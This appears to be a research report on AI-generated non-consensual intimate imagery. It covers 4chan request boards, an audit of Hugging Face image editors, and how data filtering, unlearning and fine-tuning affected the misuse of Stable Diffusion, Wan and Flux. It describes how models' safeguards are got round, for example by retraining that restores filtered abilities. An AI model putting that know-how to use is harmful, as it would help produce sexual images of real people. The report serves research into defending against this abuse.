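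These communities have since moved more than once. The threads on the random board migrated to Adult Requests on 21 November 2025, and that board closed abruptly in May 2026. Dozens of guides to AI image-making then circulated on 4chan's Technology board, according to *4chan Users Are Sharing Tools and Tips for Homebrewing AI Deepfake Porn* (2026), a September article by Open Measures, which makes tools for tracking harmful online content. Most of the guides contained links to tools, instructions for running them offline and collections of adapters. They seldom mentioned NCII, but the replies often did. Hugging Face was among the sites users linked to most often when discussing AI images, although many of those discussions were harmless.

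Some activity has also moved to private channels that researchers can't see. Oehmig (2026), in *High risk, small platforms*, analysed 7,616 posts from 4chan between December 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 318 mentioned the messaging app Kik and 271 mentioned Discord, often as places to continue an exchange in private. However, in October 2026 a researcher who co-wrote *It Takes a Forum* told the University of Florida that people were still posting such images publicly on 4chan.

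### Private individuals as targets

Most of the models counted on the hubs were of famous people, but on Adult Requests, 55.8% of the abusive items showed someone whom Cui and colleagues classified as a private individual (53.5% of images and 60.3% of videos). The share was higher among requests, at 74.8%. The researchers counted actors and singers as celebrities, as well as politicians, athletes and influencers with more than 10,000 followers.

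These are shares of items and requests, not of people. The researchers found 2,700 different celebrities, and the ten most frequent accounted for 15.7% of the celebrity items. They didn't count the private individuals, but reported that each appeared in only a few items. Private individuals therefore probably make up more than 55.8% of the people harmed.

Cui and colleagues attribute the high share to a change in technique. Training an identity adapter takes about 20 clear photographs, which are easy to find for a film star but often not for a colleague. An undressing model needs only one photograph, which it alters directly, and a video model can animate a single photograph. The photograph supplies the likeness in both cases, so the user doesn't need an identity adapter. The higher private share among videos and the smaller role of Stable Diffusion XL in images of people who are not famous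 both fit this explanation.

Some people make adapters of private individuals. On the random board, one user asked how to make sexual images of acquaintances. Another told them to follow the usual guide with different photographs, and claimed to have made adapters "of every girl I know".

The 55.8% private share comes from a classifier that used two instances of Google's Gemini model. One tried to recognise the face, and the other checked the answer against the whole picture. Together they classified 88 of 100 test images correctly. If 12% of all the items were misclassified and every error went the same way, the true private share could be as low as 44% or as high as 68%.

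The errors probably inflated the private share more than they reduced it. The researchers had instructed Gemini to name a celebrity only when very confident, so it may well have labelled lesser-known actors or influencers as private. It would also have labelled invented people as private, since no earlier step removed them. Among requests, however, private people would still be the majority in the same worst case, which would reduce their share from about 75% to 63%.

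Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) reached a similar conclusion about the same board in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, for which they hand-labelled 1,000 opening posts from November 2024 to September 2025. They found that 86.1% were requests for fabricated sexual images. Most of these requests seemed to concern private individuals, whom users often described as wives, girlfriends, colleagues or classmates. Oehmig also found requests for images of acquaintances, relatives and public figures, but didn't estimate the share of each.

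This agreement supports the finding that private people were the board's main targets, but it undermines the claim that they had recently replaced celebrities. Most requests in the earlier sample already concerned private people, and Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro note that users had made such requests when the usual tool was Photoshop. Cui and colleagues compare their 55.8% with "only 4.7% in prior studies", but the body of their paper gives no source for the 4.7%. One of the main earlier studies examined MrDeepFakes, a marketplace that permitted only celebrity targets.

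The share of requests that target celebrities depends heavily on the forum. On the random board, Medeiros and colleagues counted 6,098 posts requesting celebrities and 190 requesting private individuals, so celebrities made up 97%. That community preferred to generate images locally with adapters, and its guides supplied adapters of celebrities. Adult Requests mainly served people who had a photograph and wanted someone else to do the work. The random-board community moved to Adult Requests in November 2025, two months before Cui and colleagues began collecting data, and may have raised the share of celebrities there.

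The number of private people affected may still have grown. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro used activity on 4chan's other adult boards to estimate how many posts Adult Requests would have received if it had followed the same trend. From late April 2025, it received an average of 3,294 more posts a week than this estimate. The difference was more extreme than for any of the nine comparison boards, although with so few boards this would happen by chance one time in ten. If private people remained the main targets and their share did not change, more of them would have been affected each week as the board grew.

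A ban on identity adapters offers these people little protection, because they can be targeted without anyone publishing a model of them. A hub that searched its pages for their names would find nothing.

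## The 2026 audit of image editors hosted on Hugging Face

Many Spaces on Hugging Face are free image editors that run in the browser. The visitor uploads a picture, types an instruction and receives the altered picture. A person who wants to undress someone in a photograph therefore doesn't have to download a model or ask strangers on a forum. In the summer of 2026, as the European Union prepared a ban on nudification apps, the European non-profit AI Forensics examined whether anything prevented people from using these editors for that purpose.

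*Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026) puts the number of Spaces on Hugging Face at 1.5 million. Some creators built theirs expressly to undress people. Users also posted comparisons of nudification services on the site, judging them by cost and by how well they preserved the person's face. But the audit mainly concerns general editors, which people also use to restore old photographs or remove a background. It examined whether Spaces had safeguards, whether the models behind them would undress a person, and what visitors asked for.

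### Looking for safeguards in the code

On 25 June 2026 the researchers collected the most-liked Spaces in 14 categories of generative task, up to 100 from each. They then used a language model, GLM-5.2, to read the source code of the Spaces that produce images or video. It looked for input moderation, which checks the user's text or picture before generation starts, and output moderation, which checks the result before the user sees it.

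Only 3% of the Spaces had output moderation, and none had input moderation. The audit reviewed nearly 500 Spaces, according to a letter to Hugging Face from the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026), so about 15 had an output filter. Most of these used the safety classifier that came with Stable Diffusion. People who download the model can switch the classifier off, but visitors to a Space can't, because the code runs on a server. Someone could still copy a Space's public code, delete the filter and publish the result as a new Space.

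A code review finds only the safeguards that a Space's creator wrote. It would miss a model's training to refuse sexual requests, or filtering by an outside company that the Space sends requests to. GLM-5.2's assessments of the code could also be wrong, and Bouchaud and Semenzin describe no manual check of them.

The audit also doesn't report how many of the Spaces could have produced a nude image. A Space that only enlarges pictures has little need for a filter, so the other 97%, which had no visible filter, may include Spaces that can't undress people.

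### Testing the models

The researchers tested whether the models themselves had safeguards. They identified the models behind the Spaces that Hugging Face ranked as most relevant in its image-editing category. They then gave each model a picture of a clothed woman, which they had generated with AI to avoid harming a real person, and asked in a few plain words for a topless version. Seven of the nine models complied. Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*, notes that Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT refuse this kind of request.

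The researchers prompted the models directly, but accounts of this result often describe it as a test of the Spaces. The committee's letter, for example, refers to seven of nine "image-editing Spaces". A Space could have added a filter that its model lacked, although the code review suggests that few did. Loupia refers to seven of the nine most-used editing tools, but the ranking was by relevance, not use.

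Nine models are too few to estimate what share of all editors on the site would comply, but these nine powered the tools that Hugging Face showed visitors first. Each model was tested with only one request, so the two that didn't comply might have done so if the researchers had reworded or repeated it.

### Logging what visitors asked for

Hugging Face has published no data on what people type into Spaces, so the researchers set up their own image-editing Spaces and recorded what visitors submitted over one week. These Spaces looked like working tools, but they never made a picture and returned a generic error message to every request.

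After removing duplicates, they had 1,081 requests in 33 languages. To spare the team from reading them all, they used Google's Gemma 4, an open model that can interpret both text and pictures, to sort them. The report gives the results as percentages, which correspond to roughly these numbers:

| Type of request | Published share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| All requests | – | 1,081 |
| Sexual | 73% of all requests | 789 |
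| Undressing or sexualising a person in the uploaded picture | 83% of sexual requests | 655 |
| The same, where the person was a woman | 95% of the row above | 622 |
| Involving a minor | 6.7% of sexual requests | 53 |
| Involving a recognisable person | 3.6% of all requests | 39 |

About 61% of all requests therefore sought to undress or sexualise someone in a picture. These may include some of the 53 requests involving minors. A working editor that fulfilled the requests involving minors would have produced child abuse imagery.

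The 655 requests may not all have been attempts to make NCII. Bouchaud and Semenzin acknowledge that they couldn't tell how many of the people pictured were real rather than AI-generated, or whether anyone had consented. A few visitors may have uploaded pictures of themselves.

The small number of recognisable people fits the evidence from 4chan's Adult Requests board, where about three quarters of requests concerned private individuals. Images of celebrities may also be a small part of the demand for these tools. But Gemma can recognise only faces it has learned, so some minor public figures were probably counted as ordinary people.

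### How reliable the percentages are

The researchers checked a subset of Gemma's decisions by hand but published no error rate. The main result would hold even if that rate were fairly high. If Gemma had misclassified 10% of all the requests, and every mistake had been in the same direction, the true share of sexual requests would still be between 63% and 83%.

The figure for minors is more sensitive to classification errors because it counts a small group within a much larger one. If Gemma had misclassified adults as minors in 3% of the other sexual requests, about 23 of the 53 cases would be wrong. Gemma could also have missed some minors. Even about 30 such requests in a week would be alarming for a few Spaces that nobody had advertised.

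The number of people who made the requests is unknown. To protect visitors' privacy, the researchers recorded no accounts or internet addresses, so one person who tried twenty different instructions would count twenty times. The error message may have inflated the sexual share of requests by encouraging such repeats. A visitor who suspected that a filter had blocked a sexual request had a reason to reword it, while someone who wanted a background removed would probably have gone to another editor.

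Removing duplicates could also have inflated the share of sexual requests. People tend to phrase routine edits in the same few words, while many sexual requests are long and specific. If the researchers treated requests with the same text as duplicates, the same routine request from a hundred visitors would count as one request. They would have avoided this problem if they also compared the uploaded pictures, but they didn't report which method they used.

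The logging also raised an ethical problem, because the people in the uploaded pictures had not agreed to the visitors' requests or to the study. Gemma evidently processed the pictures as well as the text, since it sorted requests by who was in them. The Spaces carried a notice asking visitors not to submit personal information or material they had no rights to, and the researchers shared their findings with Hugging Face before publication.

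### Is 73% a lower bound?

Bouchaud and Semenzin argue that 73% is a lower bound on the explicit content that such Spaces handle, because they did not present their own Spaces as sexual. This must be right for Spaces that advertise nudification, since nearly everyone who opens one comes for that purpose.

It doesn't follow for general editors, because a new and unknown Space may attract a different mix of people from a popular one. A visitor who wants to restore a family photograph can stop at the first editor on the list, but one who wants to undress someone may meet refusals or find that a favourite tool has gone, and will then try one Space after another. Visitors of the second kind would turn up at every new editor, so they would make up a larger share of its traffic than of the best-known editors' traffic.

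The sample is also small. The researchers don't report how many Spaces they ran, but their Spaces received about 150 distinct requests a day in total, on a site with 1.5 million Spaces. The audit is therefore good evidence that many people try to use ordinary editors to make sexual images, but much weaker evidence of how common such requests are across the site, where their share could be above or below 73%. The creators of a few popular editors could provide a better estimate by classifying a random sample of the requests they receive.

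The audit's three tests suggest that existing Spaces very likely turn photographs of real people into nudes regularly. Most of the leading models complied, hardly any Spaces had a visible filter, and visitors to an unadvertised editor made hundreds of such requests in a week. The audit did not observe an existing Space producing such an image, and could hardly have tried to do so ethically.

### Why a search for abusive fine-tunes misses these tools

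A general editor takes the person's likeness from the uploaded photograph, so its page does not include a victim's name. Its model may also come directly from a well-known developer, with no abusive fine-tune in its lineage.

The usual methods of moderating a hub therefore miss these editors. Searching titles and tags finds only the Spaces whose creators advertise nudification. A blocklist of hashes doesn't help either, because the file is a general tool with many harmless uses. Even in the audit, about 290 of the requests were for ordinary edits. Deleting every editor that can undress a person would also take these tools away from the people who made those requests.

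A moderator has to look at what a tool does with a particular request, and whether they can depends on where the model runs.

| | Downloading a model file | Using a Space |
|---|---|---|
| Where the model runs | On the user's computer | Usually on Hugging Face's servers |
| What the user needs | Suitable hardware and some skill | A browser |
| What passes through the site | The file, once | Every photograph, instruction and result |
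| Effect of removing it | Existing copies still work | The tool stops working for every visitor |

Hugging Face's servers are usually involved in making each picture, so the company can block a request or withhold a result, which it can't do with a downloaded file. Removing a hosted editor is also more effective than removing a downloadable file because visitors keep no copy of the tool, although its creator can open a new Space with the same model.

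Running the model also makes Hugging Face more responsible for the outcome, at least morally. A company that only stores a general editor can fairly argue that it doesn't know what people do with it after downloading it. That argument is weaker when the company's own servers produce the pictures, and weaker still after an audit has shown what visitors ask for.

Hugging Face shares control of a Space with others. The creator writes the code and chooses the model, another company may have trained that model, and some Spaces send the image editing to an outside provider. Any of them could add a safeguard but can also leave that to the others, and the code review suggests that creators mostly do.

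### Hugging Face's reply

According to the Joint Economic Committee's letter, which cites WIRED, Hugging Face acknowledged a "gap" in how some developers of image-editing tools adopt safeguards and said it was working on the problem. It also said filtering prompts or scanning results across the whole platform would not be technically possible.

The second point has some merit. Civitai can filter prompts and results on its own image generator because it controls the whole system. Each Space runs code that its creator wrote, and requests have no standard format. A single filter for 1.5 million Spaces, many of which don't handle images, would be hard to build.

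But Hugging Face could reduce the problem without such a filter. It already groups Spaces by task, so it could require the creators of image editors to include a standard safety check, and remove editors that lack one. A creator might disable the check later, so the company would need a way to verify that it still worked.

On 5 August, AI Forensics updated the web page for its audit, *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), to describe a prototype that automatically tests whether an app can generate non-consensual intimate imagery. The group ran the prototype on apps in Hugging Face Spaces and found some that could. Because the prototype tests the app itself, Hugging Face could use this approach without reading visitors' requests, which would be better for privacy than scanning everything they upload.

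A test of this kind would flag general editors along with dedicated nudification tools. Hugging Face could remove a Space that exists only to undress people, but it should ask the creator of a general editor to add a filter, then test the editor again. It would also have to repeat the test whenever a creator changed the code or the model.

The audit describes Spaces as they were in June and July 2026, and its disclaimer notes that Hugging Face may have changed its moderation since then. The audit excluded private Spaces and those that require permission to enter.

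### The Senate letter and the French referral

Senator Margaret Hassan, the senior Democrat on the Joint Economic Committee, wrote to Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, on 30 July, two days after the audit came out. Her letter, which is not a subpoena, asked for answers by 20 August.

Several of Hassan's questions concern facts that an outside audit can't establish. She asked what review a Space went through before it became public, how many Spaces the company had identified as capable of making NCII, and how many it had removed. She also asked whether Hugging Face had ever tried to filter prompts or scan results and, if so, what technical limits had stopped it. A detailed answer to this last question would show whether the company had tested these measures or only assumed they wouldn't work.

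The letter also asked how a person could notify Hugging Face that someone had used one of its tools to make NCII of them. Victims would have trouble identifying the tool, as they do when reporting a model to Civitai, and a Space leaves no file on the user's computer that might help identify it.

France's children's commissioner, Sarah El Haïry, referred the matter to the European Commission, to Pharos, the police service that handles reports of illegal online content, and to Arcom, which regulates broadcasting and online platforms. A referral is a request for the authorities to examine a case, not a finding that the company broke the law.

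### Nvidia's purchase of the company

On 3 September 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia announced that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Nvidia's chief executive, Huang (2026), promised that the site would remain open to models from every developer and would not require Nvidia's chips. He listed safety among the things Nvidia's engineering could help improve, but didn't mention NCII or the moderation of Spaces.

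The purchase would weaken any argument that Hugging Face can't afford better moderation. Estrada (2026) in *Fortune* put Hugging Face's annualised revenue at roughly $150 million, and the purchase price was about 86 times that. Before the deal, a lead researcher on the audit, quoted in Hassan's letter, had already said that a lack of "the means or will to moderate" should not exempt the company from responsibility.

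Nvidia's promise of openness allows stricter rules on Spaces. The site could accept every developer's models for download but require a filter on the image editors it runs itself.

The US Justice Department's questions about the deal concern competition. According to *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026), officials want to know whether Nvidia would "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and whether it could use the site to hurt rivals. On 4 December, *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that the companies still expected to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027. Until it closes, Hugging Face's present management decides how to moderate Spaces.

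## How release choices affected misuse: Stable Diffusion, Flux and Wan

Most of the adapters and checkpoints on the hubs derive from a few base models, whose developers took different precautions before publishing the weights. Stability AI trained the first version of Stable Diffusion on data that contained sexual images, then filtered such images out for the second. Alibaba reported filtering the data for its video model, Wan. Black Forest Labs reported filtering the data for FLUX.2 and training the model further against abuse. The fine-tunes that users made from each model give some evidence of which precautions mattered.

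### Stable Diffusion with and without sexual training data

Stability AI released several 1.x versions of Stable Diffusion between August and October 2022. It trained them on LAION-5B, a lightly filtered collection of billions of captioned pictures from the web. For version 2.0, released that November, the company used part of the same collection and removed adult content with an automatic filter. SDXL followed in July 2023. Its technical report doesn't discuss sexual training data, but Kamachee and colleagues suspect that Stability AI started including it again after users complained about version 2.

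They counted each generation's derivatives on Civitai and compared how many were tagged as sexual with how many were not. The last column is calculated from their figures.

| Base model | Sexual derivatives | Ratio of sexual to other | Other derivatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.x | 37,075 | 0.49 | about 75,700 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.x | 186 | 0.20 | about 930 |
| SDXL | 19,015 | 0.69 | about 27,600 |

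Posted images show the same pattern. Three searches for sexual images returned 128 results in total for Stable Diffusion version 2, at least 179,345 for version 1 and at least 300,000 for SDXL.

These are counts of sexual material, not of NCII. Searching for NCII itself would be legally and ethically risky, so Kamachee and colleagues assume that the two rise and fall together. The assumption is reasonable for comparing models, but many sexual derivatives depict invented people or cartoon characters.

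### Splitting the gap in two

Version 1 has 199 times as many sexual derivatives as version 2. The number of sexual derivatives equals the number of other derivatives multiplied by the ratio between them, so the gap splits into two factors:

37,075 / 186 ≈ (75,700 / 930) × (0.49 / 0.20)

199 ≈ 81 × 2.45

The factor of 81 reflects lower adoption of version 2, since people made far fewer derivatives of it for any purpose, including landscapes and cartoon styles. The factor of 2.45 reflects a difference in what the derivatives were for. About 33% of version 1's derivatives were sexual, compared with 17% of version 2's.

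If version 2 had been as popular as version 1 for non-sexual purposes and had kept its own ratio of 0.20, it would have had about 15,100 sexual derivatives, 59% fewer than version 1. It actually had 99.5% fewer, so how much credit filtering deserves depends mainly on whether it caused version 2's low adoption.

### Why so few people adopted version 2

Some users did blame the filter. Kamachee and colleagues quote a Reddit post saying that people had abandoned version 2 because it couldn't make sexual images. But another post called version 2 "pretty poor for celebrities, artists, and NSFW content", which suggests that users had more than one complaint.

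Stability AI changed more than the filtering in version 2 of Stable Diffusion. Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, point out that the 2.x versions also work at a higher resolution and use a different text encoder, the component that turns a prompt into numbers. A new encoder may not recognise the same names and styles, so someone who wanted pictures in the manner of a particular painter could have had good reason to stay with version 1, regardless of what the filter had removed. Anyone who switched also had to give up a growing library of adapters, because those made for version 1 didn't work with version 2.

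Filtering can also make a model worse at harmless subjects. When Creţu and colleagues removed pictures of children from a training set, the resulting model had trouble drawing playgrounds and drew fewer young women when given the prompt "woman". An automatic nudity filter could similarly discard beach photographs or portraits. If it did, poorer quality would be a result of filtering rather than a separate explanation.

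The popularity of SDXL doesn't show how much filtering mattered, because SDXL was also a larger and better model. Filtering probably explains much of the change in composition and some of the low adoption, but the 199-fold gap overestimates its effect. Because version 1 remained available, anyone who wanted sexual images could keep using it and had little reason to retrain version 2. More people would have retrained version 2 if version 1 had never existed.

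### Wan: a developer that reported filtering

Alibaba released Wan with the stated goal of "fostering the growth of the video generation community". *Wan* (2025), the technical report by Alibaba's Wan Team, covers sexual content in one sentence, which says that an internal model scored all the training data for inappropriate content and that the team filtered the data by these scores. This filter and several others, including ones for blur, watermarks and overexposure, together removed about half of the original collection. The report doesn't give the cut-off score or say how much of the removed material was sexual.

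Wan nevertheless became the leading open model for sexual video. Kamachee and colleagues compared ten families of open video models with more than 10,000 monthly downloads on Hugging Face in October 2025. They searched for each family on Reddit, Civitai and a site that archives Civitai's models, then calculated each family's share of the ordinary results and of the sexual results.

| Where they searched | Wan's share of ordinary results | Wan's share of sexual results | Ratio |
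|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit communities | 15.8% | 40.1% | 2.5 |
| Models on Civitai and the archive | 41.2% | 62.0% | 1.5 |
| Videos on Civitai | 90.6% | 94.1% | 1.04 |

The last row shows that Wan's lead in sexual video on Civitai mostly reflects its popularity there, since it also accounts for nine tenths of the ordinary videos. On Reddit, Wan is much more prominent in the sexual communities than in the others. Wan's smallest version runs on an ordinary gaming computer, which probably made it more popular with both groups.

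Several things could explain why the filter didn't prevent this. Alibaba may have set the cut-off too leniently, or its classifier may have missed a lot. Users may have taught the model what the filter had removed, since Civitai hosts thousands of adapters that specialise video models for sexual content. Wan can also animate a user's picture, and a sexual picture would provide much of what the model hadn't learned. Testing the original model without adapters would show whether the filter had let too much through. Alibaba didn't reply when Kamachee and colleagues asked for details.

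### What ten video developers disclosed

The researchers also read the technical reports and licences of all ten families and contacted the developers. Only CogVideoX's developers replied, with a short email.

| Measure | Families with any report of it | Which |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering sexual training data | 2 | Wan (one sentence), CogVideoX (by email) |
| Removing the ability after training, or resisting retraining | 0 | – |
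| Testing for sexual content | 2 | Cosmos, CogVideoX (by email) |
| Testing after hostile fine-tuning | 0 | – |
| Staged release | 0 | – |
| Licence that forbids NCII | 5 | Stable Video Diffusion, Stable Virtual Camera, HunyuanVideo, AnimateDiff-Lightning, Cosmos |

The most common measure was a licence term. It takes the least effort to add but is the hardest to enforce on someone who runs the model at home. Three families (LTX-Video, SeedVR2 and Mochi 1) had no reported measures.

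Disclosure doesn't predict misuse in this small group. Mochi 1's developer reported nothing, yet the model's share of sexual models on Civitai and the archive was a twentieth of its share of ordinary ones. Stable Video Diffusion's licence includes a detailed ban on NCII, but the model accounted for 45.5% of the results in the sexual Reddit communities. Developers may also have taken precautions without publishing them. Kamachee and colleagues acknowledge that they have too little information to connect a particular precaution to the misuse that followed. They add that most developers have little incentive to disclose more than their competitors, because doing so invites more criticism.

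### What Black Forest Labs reported for Flux

Black Forest Labs, whose founders include some of the researchers behind Stable Diffusion, released the first Flux models in August 2024. Makers of identity adapters on Civitai quickly adopted them. In March 2025 the company joined the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works against child sexual abuse imagery online. Membership gave the company access to the charity's technical tools, according to *IWF and Black Forest Labs join forces to combat harmful AI-generated content* (Internet Watch Foundation, 2025).

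Black Forest Labs began releasing FLUX.2 in November 2025, with a much fuller account of its safeguards. The company's *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) states that it filtered nude and pornographic pictures out of the training data, then ran several rounds of fine-tuning to stop the model from producing non-consensual intimate imagery from written prompts or uploaded photographs. The company also supplies filters with the weights and asks websites to take down services that misuse its models.

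Before releasing the five open FLUX.2 models, the company also hired an outside firm, Cinder, to attack them and leading open models from other companies. Cinder used about 3,800 prompts, including direct requests for forbidden images, disguised requests, and requests to undress a person in a photograph. Human reviewers counted a result as potential NCII if it showed an identifiable person undressed.

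Black Forest Labs reports that its models failed less than a tenth as often as other popular open models. The fine-tuning removed 77–98% of the failures found in earlier versions. The smallest models, which are the easiest to run at home, failed least.

These are the most detailed results any developer discussed here has published, but they have limits. Cinder worked on the company's instructions, and no unaffiliated group appears to have repeated the comparison. The company also published the failure rates relative to the worst model tested, Tencent's Hunyuan Image 3.0, so readers can't tell how often a prompt succeeded. This matters because users can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability r, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

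1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

With an invented success rate of 20%, a user needs 14 attempts for a 95% chance of success. With a rate of 2%, the user needs 149. At ten seconds a picture, the tenfold improvement lengthens the work from about two minutes to 25. That would deter some people, and a website could notice the repeated attempts and block the account. But nobody can block a user who runs the model at home. (The formula assumes that attempts are independent. A request that the model never fulfils would fail however often the user repeated it.)

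The evaluation's most important limit, which Black Forest Labs states itself, is that it couldn't measure what happens after someone fine-tunes the model or adds an adapter. The company expects its safeguards to increase the skill, data and computing power needed for such changes. It may be right, but most of the sexual models traced so far are derivatives, so the test left out the main route to abuse on the hubs.

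The test is more relevant to image editing. FLUX.2 can copy a person's appearance from a reference picture without further training, so it matters a great deal whether the unmodified model will undress that person, especially if the user doesn't know how to fine-tune.

Licences and access controls did less to prevent misuse. The licence for the largest model, FLUX.2 dev, requires users to run filters or review results by hand. Black Forest Labs says it may check known deployers at random, but it wouldn't know about someone using the model privately. Two of the smallest models have the Apache 2.0 licence, which contains no such requirement. On Hugging Face, users must accept the company's terms before they can download FLUX.2 dev, but the software company Unsloth has republished the same weights without that step, as its page *FLUX.2 dev* states. The licence still applies to the copy, but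 Black Forest Labs doesn't learn who downloads it.

FLUX 3 came out in July 2026. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, and Black Forest Labs' *Template for the Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) describes the pictures and videos as "safety-filtered". It doesn't explain what the filter removed or how well it worked. An outside evaluation, AIAL's *FLUX.3* (2026), scored the document for qualities such as clarity and completeness but did not test the model. The European Open Source AI Index had found no list of data sources for FLUX.2 dev.

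### How much filtering the data can do

Creţu and colleagues ran the most direct test of filtering on image models. They trained pairs of models from scratch, using the design of Stable Diffusion 1, and varied only the filter within each pair. This avoids the main weakness of comparing Stable Diffusion 1 and 2, which differ in more than filtering.

The researchers were concerned about child abuse imagery, which they couldn't legally or ethically generate, so they used pictures of a child wearing glasses as a stand-in. They removed children from the training data but left in adults with glasses. They then tested whether the model would combine children and glasses anyway, as a model might combine a clothed person with nudity it had learned elsewhere.

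The first difficulty was finding the images of children. The best of more than 20 automatic detectors found 94% of them in one collection, but also wrongly flagged 35% of the images without children. A detector that misses 6% of the images of children would leave millions of them in a collection of billions of pictures.

Users could still obtain the forbidden combination from the filtered models with high probability in at most 12 prompts, although the children looked at least six years older than those from the unfiltered models. The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on 1,000 pictures of children, which took 16 minutes. Afterwards, users needed about as few prompts as with the unfiltered models. Fine-tuning could restore the ability even when the filter had removed every picture of children.

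The researchers conclude that current filters of this kind give open models no protection. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) are more hopeful in *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update*, citing evidence that filtering protects open models more robustly than later changes do. The two conclusions may concern different kinds of ability. Bengio and colleagues note that filtering seems to work better against complex abilities, such as helping to develop weapons, than against simple ones, such as producing offensive text. Generating a naked body is probably closer to the simple kind, because a model trained on many pictures of clothed people has already learned most of what it needs, and a small number of additional pictures can supply the rest.

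"No protection" is also accurate only for users who are willing to retrain the model. The history of Stable Diffusion 2 suggests that many people won't retrain a model if another one already does what they want.

No one knows how thoroughly developers must filter training data to stop a model from learning to make unwanted images. *Position: Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* (2026) lists as an open problem whether removing, say, 99.9% of such images would be enough. For child abuse imagery, the law prevents researchers from directly testing whether the filtering worked. That obstacle doesn't apply to tests for adult nudity, so developers have less excuse for omitting them.

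### Removing an ability and keeping it out

A developer can also train a finished model to lose an ability, a technique known as unlearning or concept erasure. It costs much less than training a new model on cleaner data. Stability AI now does something similar. It says in its *Annual Integrity Transparency Report* that it applies fine-tuning and "safety LoRAs" before release, guided by the results of its own attempts to break the model.

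Unlearning usually suppresses an ability without destroying it. Bengio and colleagues report that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can restore the ability. Much of the research doesn't address this threat. *TEA* (2026), for example, presents a method for removing nudity and other concepts from image models and tests it against users who craft clever prompts, but explicitly leaves out users who change the weights. Such a method could be useful on a website that runs the model itself, but a good score on this kind of test is weak evidence of how an open model would fare.

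Other researchers try to make the removal last. In a technique called immunization, the developer simulates an attacker fine-tuning the model and adjusts the weights so that the attacker's training goes badly while harmless training still works. Abdalla, Shaheen and colleagues (2025) reported in *GIFT* that their version resisted harmful fine-tuning and could still learn safe subjects. According to Kamachee and colleagues, the model resisted up to 2,500 steps of training on sexual images.

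Such results depend on how closely the real attacker resembles the simulated one. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation* that four existing protection methods were greatly weakened when the attack differed in simple ways from the simulated one. In many cases, the model relearned the forbidden ability almost as well as an unprotected one. They did not test GIFT, and their image-generation tests used painters' styles, not nudity. Even so, a developer who has tested a protected model against only one kind of fine-tuning shouldn't assume that it will resist others.

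### Testing and staged release

To find out what an open model can be made to do, a developer has to fine-tune it as an abuser would and then test the result. None of the ten video developers reported doing this. Creţu and colleagues suggest measuring the total time an abuser needs:

t₁ + t₂Q

Here t₁ is the time needed to adapt the model, t₂ is the time needed to make and check one picture, and Q is the number of attempts needed for a likely success. Testing only the unmodified model measures Q but treats t₁ as zero. The researchers argue that adapting a secure open model should take about as long as training a model from scratch. In their experiment, adapting the model took 16 minutes.

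Only the first person to adapt the model has to spend time getting around its safeguards, because once the adapter is on a hub, everyone else can download it in seconds. A developer's safeguard therefore delays most users only if hubs also remove the derivatives that undo it. Black Forest Labs says it relies on moderation by Hugging Face and Civitai as well as on its own measures. That reliance is a weak point in its plan because enforcement on Hugging Face is uneven.

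Staged release means offering a model through the developer's own service first and publishing the weights later, if at all. The developer can watch what people ask for and fix weaknesses while it still controls every copy. OpenAI took the first of these steps in April 2022 with DALL-E 2, an image model it kept on its own servers behind several filters. Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that people used DALL-E 2 to make NCII of individuals on a large scale, although some researchers got sexual images past the filters. Stable Diffusion came out in August 2022 with open weights.

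The delay helps only if the developer uses it to look for the right problem. Stability AI ran a beta test before releasing Stable Diffusion, but reportedly did not try to make the model generate NCII. Keeping a model closed doesn't guarantee safety either, as xAI's Grok showed. Ding and colleagues also cite a WIRED investigation that found people using ChatGPT and Gemini to alter photographs of women to show them in bikinis. The developer of a closed model can at least correct such a failure for every user at once.

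### Do safeguards help once unsafe models are in circulation?

Versions of Stable Diffusion from 2022 are still easy to find. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025) observes that many older models trained on unfiltered data remain readily available, and that anyone who wants an unrestricted model can get one. Kamachee and colleagues reject what they call the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument, which holds that filtering a new model therefore reduces its quality for honest users without inconveniencing anyone else.

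Their main reply is that small obstacles change what most people do. They cite research which found that removing links to pirated films and music from search results raised legal sales by 11–14%, even though determined users could still find the copies. Many people who make NCII are teenagers with little technical skill, who may give up if the first tool they try doesn't work.

The comparison with piracy is helpful but inexact, because someone who can't find a pirated film can buy it, while no lawful product replaces NCII of a classmate. A person who meets an obstacle might therefore give up, which would be a better outcome than in the piracy case, or might pay for a nudification app that handles the technical work. The piracy figures can't show how often each would happen.

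Kamachee and colleagues also argue that early releases shape what follows. LAION published its collection of pictures in March 2022, and in December 2023 researchers found child abuse imagery in it. LAION released a cleaned version in August 2024, but models trained on the original remain in wide use. This example shows why developers should take precautions before a release, but also that unsafe models last for years.

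How much a safeguard on a new model reduces misuse depends partly on how much better the model is than older ones. The safeguard can't remove abilities that older models already have, but it can keep abusers from benefiting from the improvement. For example, Stable Diffusion 1 can't make a convincing video, so effective safeguards on the first good open video models would have protected people from a new kind of abuse. When Stability AI filtered Stable Diffusion 2, people who made sexual images mostly stayed with version 1 until SDXL arrived eight months later, which may have slowed improvement in their images.

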